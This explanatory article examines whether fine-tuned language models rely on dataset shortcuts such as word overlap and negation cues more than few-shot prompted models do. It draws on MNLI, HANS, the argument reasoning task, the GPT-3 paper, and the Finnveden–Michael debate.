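# Do fine-tuned language models exploit benchmark shortcuts more than few-shot models?

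## Fine-tuning, few-shot prompting and shortcuts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers that researchers use to compare language models. Two common ways to prepare a model for a benchmark are fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. In fine-tuning, researchers train the model further on examples of the benchmark's task, usually thousands of them. In few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, they leave the model unchanged and place a few worked examples before each test item. In both cases they measure accuracy, the share of items the model answers correctly, and publications often report fine-tuned and few-shot accuracy side by side.

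Fine-tuned and few-shot scores may not measure the same thing. The method used to build a dataset leaves accidental patterns in its items, and a model fine-tuned on thousands of those items can learn the patterns instead of the task. Researchers disagree about whether these shortcuts account for more of a fine-tuned model's score than a few-shot model's, and about what explains few-shot scores if shortcuts don't.

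### One item, answered two ways

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a long list of numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Training begins with random weights. A program feeds in a passage, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that probability slightly higher. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, most of them from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia. This first stage of training is called pretraining, and the text is the pretraining data.

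Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. In an example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor".

To fine-tune a model for this task, researchers need labelled sentence pairs. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. The model's last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, is replaced with a new layer that has random weights and one output per label. Suppose the model then receives the pair about the judge and the actor, whose correct label is "follows", and assigns 0.4 to "follows" and 0.6 to "does not follow". The error is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, −ln 0.4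 ≈ 0.92, and would be zero if that probability were 1. The training program shifts all the weights, old and new, in the direction that lowers the error, then moves on to the next batch of pairs. After training, the weights stay fixed. At test time, the model receives only the two sentences, and the label with the highest output is its answer.

Pattern-based fine-tuning keeps the model's original last layer. Researchers write a sentence pair as text, such as "The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge?", and train the model to give a high probability to "Yes" as the next word. Mosbach and colleagues used this method because it is the kind of fine-tuning closest to prompting.

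In few-shot prompting the input is longer. With two examples in the same pattern, it might be this single piece of text:

> The lawyer was advised by the actor. The actor advised the lawyer? Yes
>
> The doctors visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctors? No
>
> The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge?

The model processes all of it and produces probabilities for the next word. Suppose "Yes" gets 0.30 and "No" gets 0.12. Researchers ignore the other 0.58, which falls on words that are not labels, and take "Yes" as the answer. *Structured Prompting* (2022) gives the general formula. Given demonstrations *Z* and a test item *x*, the prediction is the label *c* that maximises P(*y*<sup>c</sup> | *Z*, *x*), where *y*<sup>c</sup> is the word or phrase that stands for label *c*. When candidate answers differed in length, Brown and colleagues mostly compared the probability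 per token to avoid penalising long answers for their length.

Few-shot prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The examples affect only the model's intermediate values for this one text, and the next test item starts again from the same weights. What the examples do is less clear. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from pretraining. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, leans towards recognition and describes in-context learning as a way to activate what the model already learned in pretraining.

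### How many examples, and whether the weights change

A typical comparison is between a model fine-tuned on several hundred thousand pairs and a model given sixteen pairs in its prompt. The two differ both in the number of examples and in whether the weights change, and these factors can be varied independently.

| | Weights stay the same | Weights change |
|---|---|---|
| **Few examples** (up to about a hundred) | Few-shot prompting | Few-shot fine-tuning |
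| **Many examples** (a thousand or more) | Many-example prompting | Ordinary fine-tuning |

Readers tend to overlook few-shot fine-tuning, partly because "few-shot" on its own has come to mean prompting. But a model's weights can also be updated on a handful of examples. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned a model on sixteen labelled pairs for forty epochs, and also put sixteen pairs in the same model's prompt without changing its weights. Since both methods used the same number of examples, the amount of data cannot explain a difference between their results.

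For a while, almost no studies tested prompting with many examples, because context windows were too short. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens, which leaves room for 10 to 100 examples depending on their length. Even 32 pairs from RTE, an inference dataset of news and Wikipedia text, overflow a window of that size. *Structured Prompting* raised the number of examples to about 1,000, and *In-Context Learning with Many Demonstration Examples* (2023) went up to 2,000. However, *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) cites recent findings that additional examples do not consistently help, especially in smaller models, where they can add noise and dilute the informative ones.

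An experiment that compares ordinary fine-tuning with few-shot prompting changes both factors in the table at once, so it cannot show which one produced the result. In many published comparisons, the models also differ in size, with the prompted model often hundreds of times larger than the fine-tuned one.

### What a shortcut is

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. For language benchmarks, it is useful to define a shortcut slightly more narrowly, as a rule that gives the right answer on a benchmark's own test items but fails once an accidental pattern is removed from the data.

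The best-studied shortcut is the word-overlap rule, which predicts that the second sentence follows from the first if all its words appear in the first, and that it does not follow otherwise. The rule correctly predicts that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor." It makes the same prediction when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", because the words are the same, but this time it is wrong. A model that answers the first pair correctly may have worked out who paid whom or only matched words, and that pair alone cannot show which.

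Comparing a model's accuracy across test sets can show whether it relies on a shortcut. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 sentence pairs, and the second sentence follows from the first in 500 of them. Suppose also that the overlap rule, which predicts that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first, agrees with the label on 90% of each group. A model that uses only this rule scores 90%. The same model scores 50% on a set where half the pairs follow regardless of overlap, and 0% on a set containing only pairs where the rule and the label disagree. A model that actually judged whether the second sentence follows would score the same on all three sets, apart from differences in how hard the sentences are.

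Real models probably use the rule on some items and solve the rest properly. If a model relies on the rule for a share *s* of the items and gets all the others right, and the rule agrees with the label on a proportion *p* of items, its accuracy is 1 − *s*(1 − *p*). With *s* at one half, accuracy is 95% on the original benchmark, 75% on the unrelated set and 50% on the exceptions. The benchmark's own test split is therefore a poor way to detect shortcuts, because going from no reliance to total reliance lowers accuracy by only ten points there, compared with a hundred on the exceptions.

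In-domain accuracy is accuracy on test items from the same source as the training or prompt examples. Out-of-domain accuracy is accuracy on items for the same task that come from elsewhere or were built differently. A challenge set is an out-of-domain set whose makers chose items on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Besides word overlap, suspected shortcuts include single words (a "never" or a "no" that triggers the answer "contradiction"), the position of the answer in a passage, and writing style (Du, He and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*).

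Contamination, a separate problem from shortcuts, occurs when the benchmark's items, or close copies of them, are in the model's training data, so the model can answer from memory. A model can learn a shortcut without seeing the test items, and the shortcut also works on new items with the same accidental pattern, where memorised answers would not help.

### The datasets

Most experiments on this question use the same few datasets. MNLI, the largest for inference, has 433,000 sentence pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, took premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and the report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. They showed each premise to a paid worker, who wrote three new sentences, called hypotheses: one that had to be true given the premise (entailment), one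 that had to be false (contradiction) and one that could be either (neutral). In one entailment pair, an air traffic controller in Boston "received" a third transmission from a flight in the premise and "got" it in the hypothesis.

This procedure is a plausible source of the overlap rule. Reusing the premise's words is a quick way to write a sentence that must be true, and Du and colleagues suggest that workers did so by deleting some of them. However, Williams and colleagues found that pure deletion accounts for only 0.9% of MNLI hypotheses. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. The label fits the rule in 2,158 of these pairs and contradicts it in 261, so the rule is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model could handle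 these by learning a second shortcut about negation and keeping the first. But all 2,419 pairs make up only about 0.6% of the training set, so the strict rule could not explain a high score on MNLI as a whole, and the 90% benchmark above is an idealisation. A looser rule, in which more shared words count in favour of "follows", would apply to many more items.

MNLI includes an out-of-domain test with five genres absent from the training data. This test is a weak check on shortcuts because the workers received the same kind of instructions for every genre, so any habits in their writing carry over. The strongest original baseline model scored 72.3% on the familiar genres and 72.1% on the new ones.

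RTE is much smaller, with about 2,500 training pairs and two labels, entailment and not-entailment. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built it for *GLUE*, a collection of nine language tasks, by combining data from a series of annual competitions.

HANS is the challenge set for both MNLI and RTE. McCoy and colleagues wrote thirty sentence templates and generated 1,000 pairs from each, 30,000 in all. Besides word overlap, the templates cover two narrower rules, that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words and that it entails any complete grammatical unit within it. A typical item has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", labelled non-entailment. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, but the overlap rule predicts that it follows in all of them. A model that uses the rule therefore scores 100% on that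 half, 0% on the other and 50% overall. Guessing also yields 50% overall, so the non-entailment half is the better test of whether a model uses the rule. The models of 2019 mostly scored below 10% on it. The items are fair to a careful reader, since three linguists averaged 97%, although crowdworkers averaged only 76%.

The same problem arises in paraphrase detection, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP, a dataset for this task, has about 364,000 training pairs of questions from the website Quora. Roughly 1,000 pairs in the corpus contain exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model gains little from using word order. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced pairs that require a model to use it. A program swapped words within real sentences and kept the results that still read naturally, and five people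 judged each pair. One pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" PAWS-QQP, the part built from Quora questions, has 677 test pairs.

An accuracy on any of these sets needs a floor for comparison. Mosbach and colleagues worked out what a model would score by giving the commoner label every time:

| Dataset | Task | Role | Score for always giving the commoner label |
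|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, without neutral pairs | Inference | In-domain | 51.2% |
| RTE | Inference | In-domain | 52.7% |
| HANS | Inference | Challenge set | 50.0% |
| QQP | Paraphrase | In-domain | 63.2% |
| PAWS-QQP | Paraphrase | Challenge set | 71.8% |

Scores on PAWS-QQP are hard to interpret because most of its pairs are not paraphrases. A model that always answers "different" scores about 72%, while one that treats shared words as proof of shared meaning scores about 28%. A model that scores 50% therefore does much better than the word-overlap shortcut but much worse than always answering "different".

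## The view that few-shot scores deserve more trust than fine-tuned ones

Suppose a fine-tuned model and a few-shot model both score 80% on the same benchmark. On one view, the few-shot score is better evidence that a model will do well on a new task, because the fine-tuned model saw thousands of the benchmark's examples and could have learned patterns found only in that benchmark. The GPT-3 paper and a post in which Lukas Finnveden extrapolated GPT-3's scores to larger models, both from 2020, make this argument.

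### The GPT-3 paper's case against fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting models that don't need a new dataset for every task. Large labelled datasets are hard to collect, people learn most language tasks from an instruction or a couple of examples, and fine-tuning on a narrow dataset encourages models to use shortcuts. They wrote that the potential to exploit spurious correlations "grows with the expressiveness of the model and the narrowness of the training distribution".

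Shortcuts depend on spurious correlations, which are accidental patterns. A model is more expressive when it can represent a wider range of rules. For example, a model that only counts words cannot learn a shortcut that depends on word order, while a large network can learn that and many subtler ones. A training distribution is narrow when its examples resemble one another more than the task requires, as when crowdworkers write every hypothesis under the same instructions. Many rules fit narrow data equally well, but only a few of them amount to doing the task, so a more expressive model has more wrong rules it could learn. Fine-tuning combines an expressive model with narrow data, because researchers make a model large so that it can absorb a huge variety of text in pretraining, and then train it on a single dataset.

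The paper cited five earlier works in support. Three of them, on natural language inference and on arguments, contain the main early evidence and come up below. In the fourth, *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence*, Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2019) reported that their models were "overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets" such as SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The fifth, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* by Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), gives more mixed support. It measured out-of-domain accuracy for seven datasets and found that larger models are not necessarily more robust, which is the result Brown and colleagues used. But it also found that pretrained models lost substantially less accuracy out of domain than older models did, and that more diverse pretraining data can help. So pretraining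 followed by fine-tuning was already an improvement on training from scratch.

Brown and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned model's score may exaggerate its ability at the underlying task, even when it matches the human score. They also thought comparing the model with humans could be unfair, since a person taking the test has not studied thousands of its items. They considered one-shot prompting, and sometimes zero-shot prompting (an instruction with no examples), the fairest comparison.

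Their claims for prompting were more cautious. They said that few-shot prompting has a "reduced potential" to learn an overly narrow distribution, and that zero-shot prompting avoids spurious correlations "unless they occur very broadly across the large corpus of pre-training data". They did not test either claim. GPT-3 could in principle be fine-tuned, but they left that to future work, so the paper has no results for the same model both fine-tuned and prompted.

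### Finnveden's argument

Finnveden's post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used the few-shot scores of the eight GPT-3 models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to project how well larger models would do. He wanted to know when such models could do economically useful work, so he had to decide how much benchmark scores show about a model's ability to do it. He later checked the projections against newer models in two follow-up posts.

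Finnveden thought this was hard to judge. Models often solve benchmarks surprisingly early by using statistical regularities that nobody had noticed, so a model may do well before it can reason as a person would about the same items. For this reason, he would not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched humans on any one of the datasets. He would have been substantially more impressed by a single model that matched humans on almost all of them with at most 100 examples of each.

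His reasons, including those he gave when defending the post, can be set out as four premises and a conclusion. Here, a heuristic is any rule that tends to give the right answer, including both shortcuts and rules of thumb that work widely.

1. A fine-tuned model can reach a high score with heuristics that work on one benchmark only.
2. A few-shot model sees too few examples of a benchmark to learn heuristics of that kind.
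3. A few-shot model that does well on many benchmarks must therefore use heuristics that serve many tasks.
4. Heuristics that serve many tasks are likelier to work on a new task of similar difficulty, whether or not they count as reasoning.
5. So a high few-shot score is better evidence about new tasks than an equally high fine-tuned score.

The inference that few-shot models rely on heuristics that serve many tasks depends on their shared weights as well as on the number of examples. Ordinary fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, and each copy can learn its own shortcuts. GPT-3 used a single set of weights to translate sentences, answer trivia questions and work out what pronouns refer to, without fine-tuning on any of those tasks. Leaving contamination aside, it had no obvious way to learn a rule that works only on MNLI.

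The argument does not require that the model understands anything. Suppose a model resolves pronouns by checking which reading gives the more probable sentence. That method would work on customer emails as well as on benchmark items, even if some people would call it mere statistics. A rule that prefers any answer containing "not" would fail on the emails. Finnveden wrote that, given enough tasks solved from a few examples, "we no longer care exactly how GPT-3 does it".

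The argument depends on judging which questions are of "similar difficulty", and people are poor judges of which questions are hard for a language model. Finnveden accepted this but expected the errors to go in both directions. Given a benchmark question and a practical question that are equally hard for the model, people would be as likely to overrate the difficulty of one as of the other. Few-shot benchmarks could then serve as a rough sample of all the questions one might ask a model, and dozens of benchmarks would be more reliable than any single one. However, as Finnveden acknowledged, dataset makers often keep only the items that an existing language model got wrong. This filtering makes the sample less fair and probably makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions.

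The task in HellaSwag is to choose the best ending to a story or a set of instructions, and people get 95.6% of the items right. GPT-3 scored 79.3% with few-shot prompting, and the best fine-tuned model scored 85.6%. By Finnveden's argument, this gap does not show that the fine-tuned model is better at judging endings in general, since some of its score may come from rules that work only on HellaSwag. He guessed that fine-tuned systems have a similar advantage in reading comprehension, where GPT-3 was well behind, because they learn which parts of a passage tend to make good answers and where those answers should start and end. He did not measure how much this raised their scores.

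The post also argues, less formally, that GPT-3 was probably not solving the benchmarks in a narrow way, because it already seemed more impressive in use than its scores suggested. This is an impression and adds little to the argument from the number of examples.

Finnveden conceded that fine-tuning is the more powerful way to get work done. He expected fine-tuned models to automate tasks long before few-shot prompting could, and did not think anyone would automate a job by describing it to a model and adding ten examples. This is consistent with his premises, because a company that fine-tunes a model on its own support requests and uses it on more of the same kind has no reason to mind if some of the learned rules work nowhere else. His argument is about which score is better evidence of a model's general ability, and that could be the few-shot score even if everyone deployed fine-tuned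 models. The language researcher Julian Michael, who debated the post with him, doubted that few-shot scores are so informative, because they depend on what a task shares with ordinary text.

### Early experiments on models trained for one benchmark

By 2020 there was good evidence for the assumption about fine-tuned models. The simplest experiment removes a part of each item that the task requires. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a text classifier on hypotheses alone, representing each one only by its words and pairs of adjacent words. The classifier never saw the premises, so it could not judge whether the hypotheses followed from them. On SNLI, an older inference dataset whose premises are photo captions, it scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for a baseline that always chooses the most common label. On MNLI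 it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the same baseline.

The classifier could do this because workers who write three hypotheses per premise fall into habits. To write a contradiction, they often added a negation, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of that label. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a detail that the premise left open, such as a purpose ("to catch a stick") or a cause. For an entailed one, they made a word more general, such as changing "dog" to "animal". Some of these habits may come from SNLI's instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors." as an entailed hypothesis for a premise about two dogs running through a field. Length was informative too, since SNLI's neutral hypotheses had a median of nine tokens, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

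No single word accounts for much of the effect. Of the five words most closely tied to contradiction in MNLI, none appears in more than 7.6% of contradictory hypotheses. The classifier reached its score by combining many weak cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models, so such cues are not limited to human writing. SNLI still has its old cues, and a hypothesis-only model in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) again relied on "not" and "nobody" as signs of contradiction.

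A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can use these cues, but better models may not. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy items, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. They then tested three strong models that saw both sentences. The best of them scored 77.0% on MNLI overall, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that most of the models' success came from easy items and that the models rely heavily on the cues.

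The results support a more moderate conclusion. Easy items make up 54% of the test set, so a model that did equally well on easy and hard items would get 54% of its correct answers from the easy ones. For this model the share was about 61%. A model that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the hard items, but this one got nearly two thirds of them right. Some of the gap between easy and hard items may also reflect a real difference in difficulty, since Gururangan and colleagues noted that easy items include legitimate inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. All three models learned inference from the dataset alone, without the language-model pretraining that comes before fine-tuning, so the experiment shows the effects of training on a narrow dataset and is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

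McCoy and colleagues did test a fine-tuned language model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned from large amounts of text by filling in hidden words, and McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the overlap rule gave the right answer:

| Rule that HANS tests | BERT's accuracy where the hypothesis follows | BERT's accuracy where it does not |
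|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words | 99% | 4% |
| The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 98% | 16% |

Difficulty alone cannot explain such a lopsided result, because crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both halves (75% and 77%). BERT did better than the three models without pretraining on two of the three rules, but was still far below chance. It was right on 39% of pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of the pairs that swap subject and object. McCoy and colleagues thought BERT most likely had the grammatical information it needed for these swaps, because in other tests it could make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Fine-tuning on MNLI had not taught it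 that this difference matters for inference.

They then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, about 8% of the original training set, and fine-tuned BERT again. Its accuracy on all six parts of HANS rose to about 100%, and its MNLI score stayed roughly the same (84.4%, from 84.1%). BERT might only have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training. Accuracy on the omitted templates varied. On "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", from which it does not follow that the lawyer saw the banker, accuracy rose from 22% to 98%. On passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, it fell from 100% to 0%. The remaining training pairs included passives whose hypothesis does not follow, and BERT may have learned a new shortcut from them, that a passive premise always means non-entailment.

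Exact percentages from a single fine-tuned model call for some caution. A follow-up by McCoy, Min and Linzen, cited in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), reports that models with similar test scores vary widely in how they generalise.

The most extreme result comes from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could link the reason to the claim. One item claims that Google is not a harmful monopoly, because people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The alternative, that they all do, would support the opposite claim. Choosing correctly seems to require some knowledge of monopolies and search engines. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language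 Arguments*, were therefore surprised when a large version of BERT, fine-tuned on only 1,210 items, reached 77% in its best of twenty runs, compared with an average of 80% for untrained people.

Niven and Kao looked for cues in the warrants and found that in 64% of items, exactly one warrant contains the word "not". Choosing that warrant gives the right answer 61% of the time. To test how well a model could score using such cues, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. They added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained BERT's entire 77%. The sum is not very convincing, because it combines the luckiest runs of different set-ups. The median run scored 67.5% with warrants alone, but fell to 57.4% when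 the reason was added and 50.3% when the claim was added instead.

Their second test is much stronger. For every item, they added a copy that negated the claim and switched the correct answer. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, and the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is right once and wrong once, so any rule that looks only at the warrants scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the balanced set, with a best run of 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that it had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result shows that a score close to the human average can come entirely from shortcuts, though it does not show that BERT was unable to learn the task from better data.

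BERT was also better at finding cues than simpler models. In the original test set, the warrant with "not" is correct only 52% of the time, so that word alone could not have produced BERT's score of 71%. Other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", also carried some information. BERT depended less on "not" than the simpler models because it had learned when to ignore it. This fits Brown and colleagues' claim that a more expressive model can exploit more spurious correlations.

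The dataset's creators nearly noticed the problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) describes an experiment that doubled the training set with reversed copies of the same kind, after which neural models did no better than guessing. The paper interprets this as showing that the task "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases". Given Niven and Kao's later work, it is more likely that the copies made the words the models were using useless for predicting the answer.

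### Why gradient training favours these cues

Fine-tuning lowers the error −ln *p*, where *p* is the model's probability for the correct label. Each training pair pushes up the output for that label in proportion to 1 − *p*. With three labels, *p* starts near one third, so 1 − *p* starts at about 0.67 for every pair. If "nobody" appears mostly in contradictions, nearly all the pairs that contain it push the same few weights in the same direction, and the model quickly learns to connect the word with that label. Who did what to whom depends on combinations of words that differ from pair to pair, so the pushes towards a general rule are less consistent.

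Learning a cue slows down the model's further learning. Suppose the cue raises *p* to 0.9 on the pairs where it works. Those pairs then push with a strength of only 0.1, even though the model has not learned the task. The exceptions still push hard, but there may be very few of them. If a second shortcut about negation covers 133 of MNLI's 261 exceptions to the strict word-overlap rule, only 128 are left, about 0.03% of the training set.

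A model trained on MNLI gains little by replacing the word-overlap shortcut with the correct rule. The shortcut is right for 89% of the MNLI pairs with complete word overlap. If a model uses only the shortcut and gives "follows" a probability of 0.89, its average loss on those pairs, counting just "follows" and "does not follow", is −0.89 ln 0.89 − 0.11 ln 0.11 ≈ 0.35. Perfect judgement would reduce this to zero. But these pairs make up 0.6% of the training set, so the average loss over the whole set would fall by only about 0.002, from a starting value of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Almost all the available improvement comes from other pairs, which helps explain why BERT could have information about subjects and objects and still not use it. The 30,000 extra pairs changed the outcome because they made exceptions to the shortcut common.

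When a cue fits the training data perfectly, learning the cue gives the same training error as learning the intended rule. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to distinguish code from prose on data in which all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. The model could have reached zero training error using either difference. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, it sorted the passages by language.

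### Which premises the experiments support

There is good evidence that fine-tuned models, at least those from 2018 and 2019, can reach high scores with heuristics that work on only one benchmark. It is less certain how much of a score these heuristics usually explain. They explained the entire score on a small argument dataset, but on MNLI the models also got most of the hard items right. McCoy and colleagues' retraining experiment suggests that the models relied on heuristics more because the dataset was narrow than because their weights were updated. If so, a score from fine-tuning on broad and balanced data might deserve as much trust as a few-shot score.

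No experiment described so far tests whether few-shot prompts contain too few examples for a model to learn a shortcut, but Niven and Kao's figures allow a rough calculation. In their 1,210 training items, "not" appears in exactly one of the two warrants about 799 times, and that warrant is correct about 519 times. If "not" were unrelated to the answer, that warrant would be correct about 400 times, give or take 14, so the pattern is far too strong to be chance. In a prompt of sixteen items, "not" would appear in exactly one warrant about eleven times, and that warrant would be correct about seven times. A word unrelated to the answer would match or beat that result 27% of the time. With 100 items, the chance falls to about 1%, but the warrants contain many more than 100 different words, so a few irrelevant ones would probably look just as useful as "not". Rare patterns are even harder to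 learn from a prompt. Sixteen random MNLI pairs have only about a 9% chance of including even one with complete word overlap.

This reasoning applies to weak or rare cues, but a model could pick up a pattern from very few examples if every example in the prompt fits it. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) found that prompted models exploit shortcuts in their prompts, and that larger models do so more. Few-shot results have also sometimes depended on examples outside the prompt. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho pointed out that earlier work had used many held-out examples to choose prompts and settings. For instance, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of examples on a development set and kept the best. This probably inflated few-shot scores, but it could convey little about a shortcut, because a choice among four settings carries at most two bits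 of information about the dataset.

There was no evidence in 2020 for the further claim that a few-shot model must be using heuristics that serve many tasks and carry over to new ones. Pretraining also uses gradient descent, and can favour easy cues in web pages and books for the same reasons that fine-tuning favours them in MNLI. A model might treat shared words as a sign of shared meaning because that is usually true in ordinary text. This heuristic would serve many tasks, as Finnveden's argument requires, but would still give the wrong answer on half of HANS.

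Gururangan, McCoy, Niven and their colleagues did not prompt any models, and Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, so none of these studies can show whether fine-tuned models use shortcuts more than few-shot models do. GPT-3's low few-shot score on ANLI, an inference benchmark whose items people wrote specifically to fool trained models, does not settle the question either, because a model can score low whether or not it uses shortcuts. Settling it takes a like-for-like comparison of fine-tuned and few-shot models on a challenge set, such as the one by Mosbach and colleagues.

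## The view that few-shot scores depend on what a task shares with ordinary text

A few-shot model sees too few examples to learn a benchmark's quirks. In the comments on *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Julian Michael, posting as julianjm, argued that it instead gets its answers from regularities that the task happens to share with ordinary text. If so, a high few-shot score shows that the task resembles ordinary text in some useful way, and it is weaker evidence about how the model would do on tasks that don't.

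### Michael's argument

Michael accepted that GPT-3 might not learn the accidental patterns that a fine-tuned model learns from thousands of examples. But GPT-3 had only learned to predict the next word in text that people wrote for their own purposes. It answers benchmark items in the same way, so its answers are reliable only when the likely continuation of the text matches what the task requires.

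Michael therefore thought of GPT-3 as a general-purpose language model, a weaker description than "general-purpose few-shot learner". Even a perfect language model could do badly at a task. If most people who answer a certain trick question online get it wrong, a model that exactly reproduced the probabilities in its training text would favour the wrong answer too. He thought this dependence on text might keep few-shot accuracy below that of both people and fine-tuned models.

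Examples in the prompt help less than one might expect. Michael considered it "basically impossible to fully specify a task" with a few examples and a short description. In the earlier prompt about the actor, the lawyer and the doctors, the first example has a passive premise and the label "Yes", and the second has an active premise and the label "No". A model could match both labels by judging whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, by answering "Yes" whenever the premise is passive, or by alternating "Yes" and "No". If the next premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge", all three methods give the correct answer, "Yes". If the hypothesis is instead "The judge paid the actor", only the first method gives the correct answer, "No".

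More examples rule out more of these accidents, but sixteen two-way labels carry at most sixteen bits of information, enough to single out one rule from 65,536. A large network can represent far more rules than that, so how it labels a new item depends mostly on its inductive bias, meaning the rules it favours before it receives any examples.

People also rely on an inductive bias to interpret brief instructions. According to Michael, a lifetime of using language with others has made them very good at working out what the other person means. GPT-3 instead has to continue the prompt plausibly, as if it were found text. The two approaches often give the same result, and Michael pointed out that GPT-3's gains were largest in factual recall, where ordinary text frequently contains the answer. He expected the results to differ in unusual cases, where a small change in wording can make the prompt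 resemble a different kind of text.

Researchers who fine-tune a model need a training set that represents the task, including its rare cases. Michael argued that with few-shot prompting, they need to write representative prompts instead. He saw no reason to expect a prompted model to handle unusual cases reliably unless researchers chose the prompt as carefully as they choose training data.

### How answer probabilities produce a choice

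A few-shot model's answer is the option with the highest probability, and Bayes' rule splits the comparison between any two options into two factors. For a prompt *x* and two possible answers *a* and *b*,

P(*a* | *x*) / P(*b* | *x*) = [P(*x* | *a*) / P(*x* | *b*)] × [P(*a*) / P(*b*)]

The first factor on the right measures how much better *a* fits the prompt than *b* does. The second measures how much more common *a* is than *b* regardless of the prompt. A benchmark is supposed to test the fit, but the model's choice depends on the product of both factors.

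*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3's choice depends on how common an option's wording is. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigns a higher probability to "USA" than to "Canada". If the option "USA" becomes "U.S. of A.", a less common name for the same country, GPT-3 assigns the higher probability to "Canada".

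For example, suppose that where text calls for an answer, "Canada" comes next once in 1,000 cases and "U.S. of A." once in 100,000. The question mentions North America, which makes "Canada" 10 times as likely as usual, and it makes "U.S. of A.", the right answer, 200 times as likely. "Canada" then has a probability of 1% and "U.S. of A." 0.2%. The wrong answer is still five times as likely because it was 100 times as common to begin with, and the question raised the right answer's probability by only 20 times as much.

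The model in this example used the question well, but the benchmark still counts its answer as wrong. Conversely, when the right answer is the common one, a model can choose it while barely using the question. How common an answer is can therefore make a few-shot score too low on one task and too high on another.

Ordinary fine-tuning largely avoids this problem. It adds a new last layer with one output per label, so the wording of the label no longer matters, and the model learns from the training set how common each label is. This helps on the benchmark but also ties the model more closely to the benchmark's label frequencies.

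### Several wordings of one answer

A language model also divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an answer. In another of Holtzman and colleagues' examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water and can use a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a model may give a higher probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. If it gives "bathtub" 55%, "puddle" 2% and "whirlpool bath" 1%, it chooses the puddle even though it has put 56% on roughly the right idea. Holtzman and colleagues called this surface form competition.

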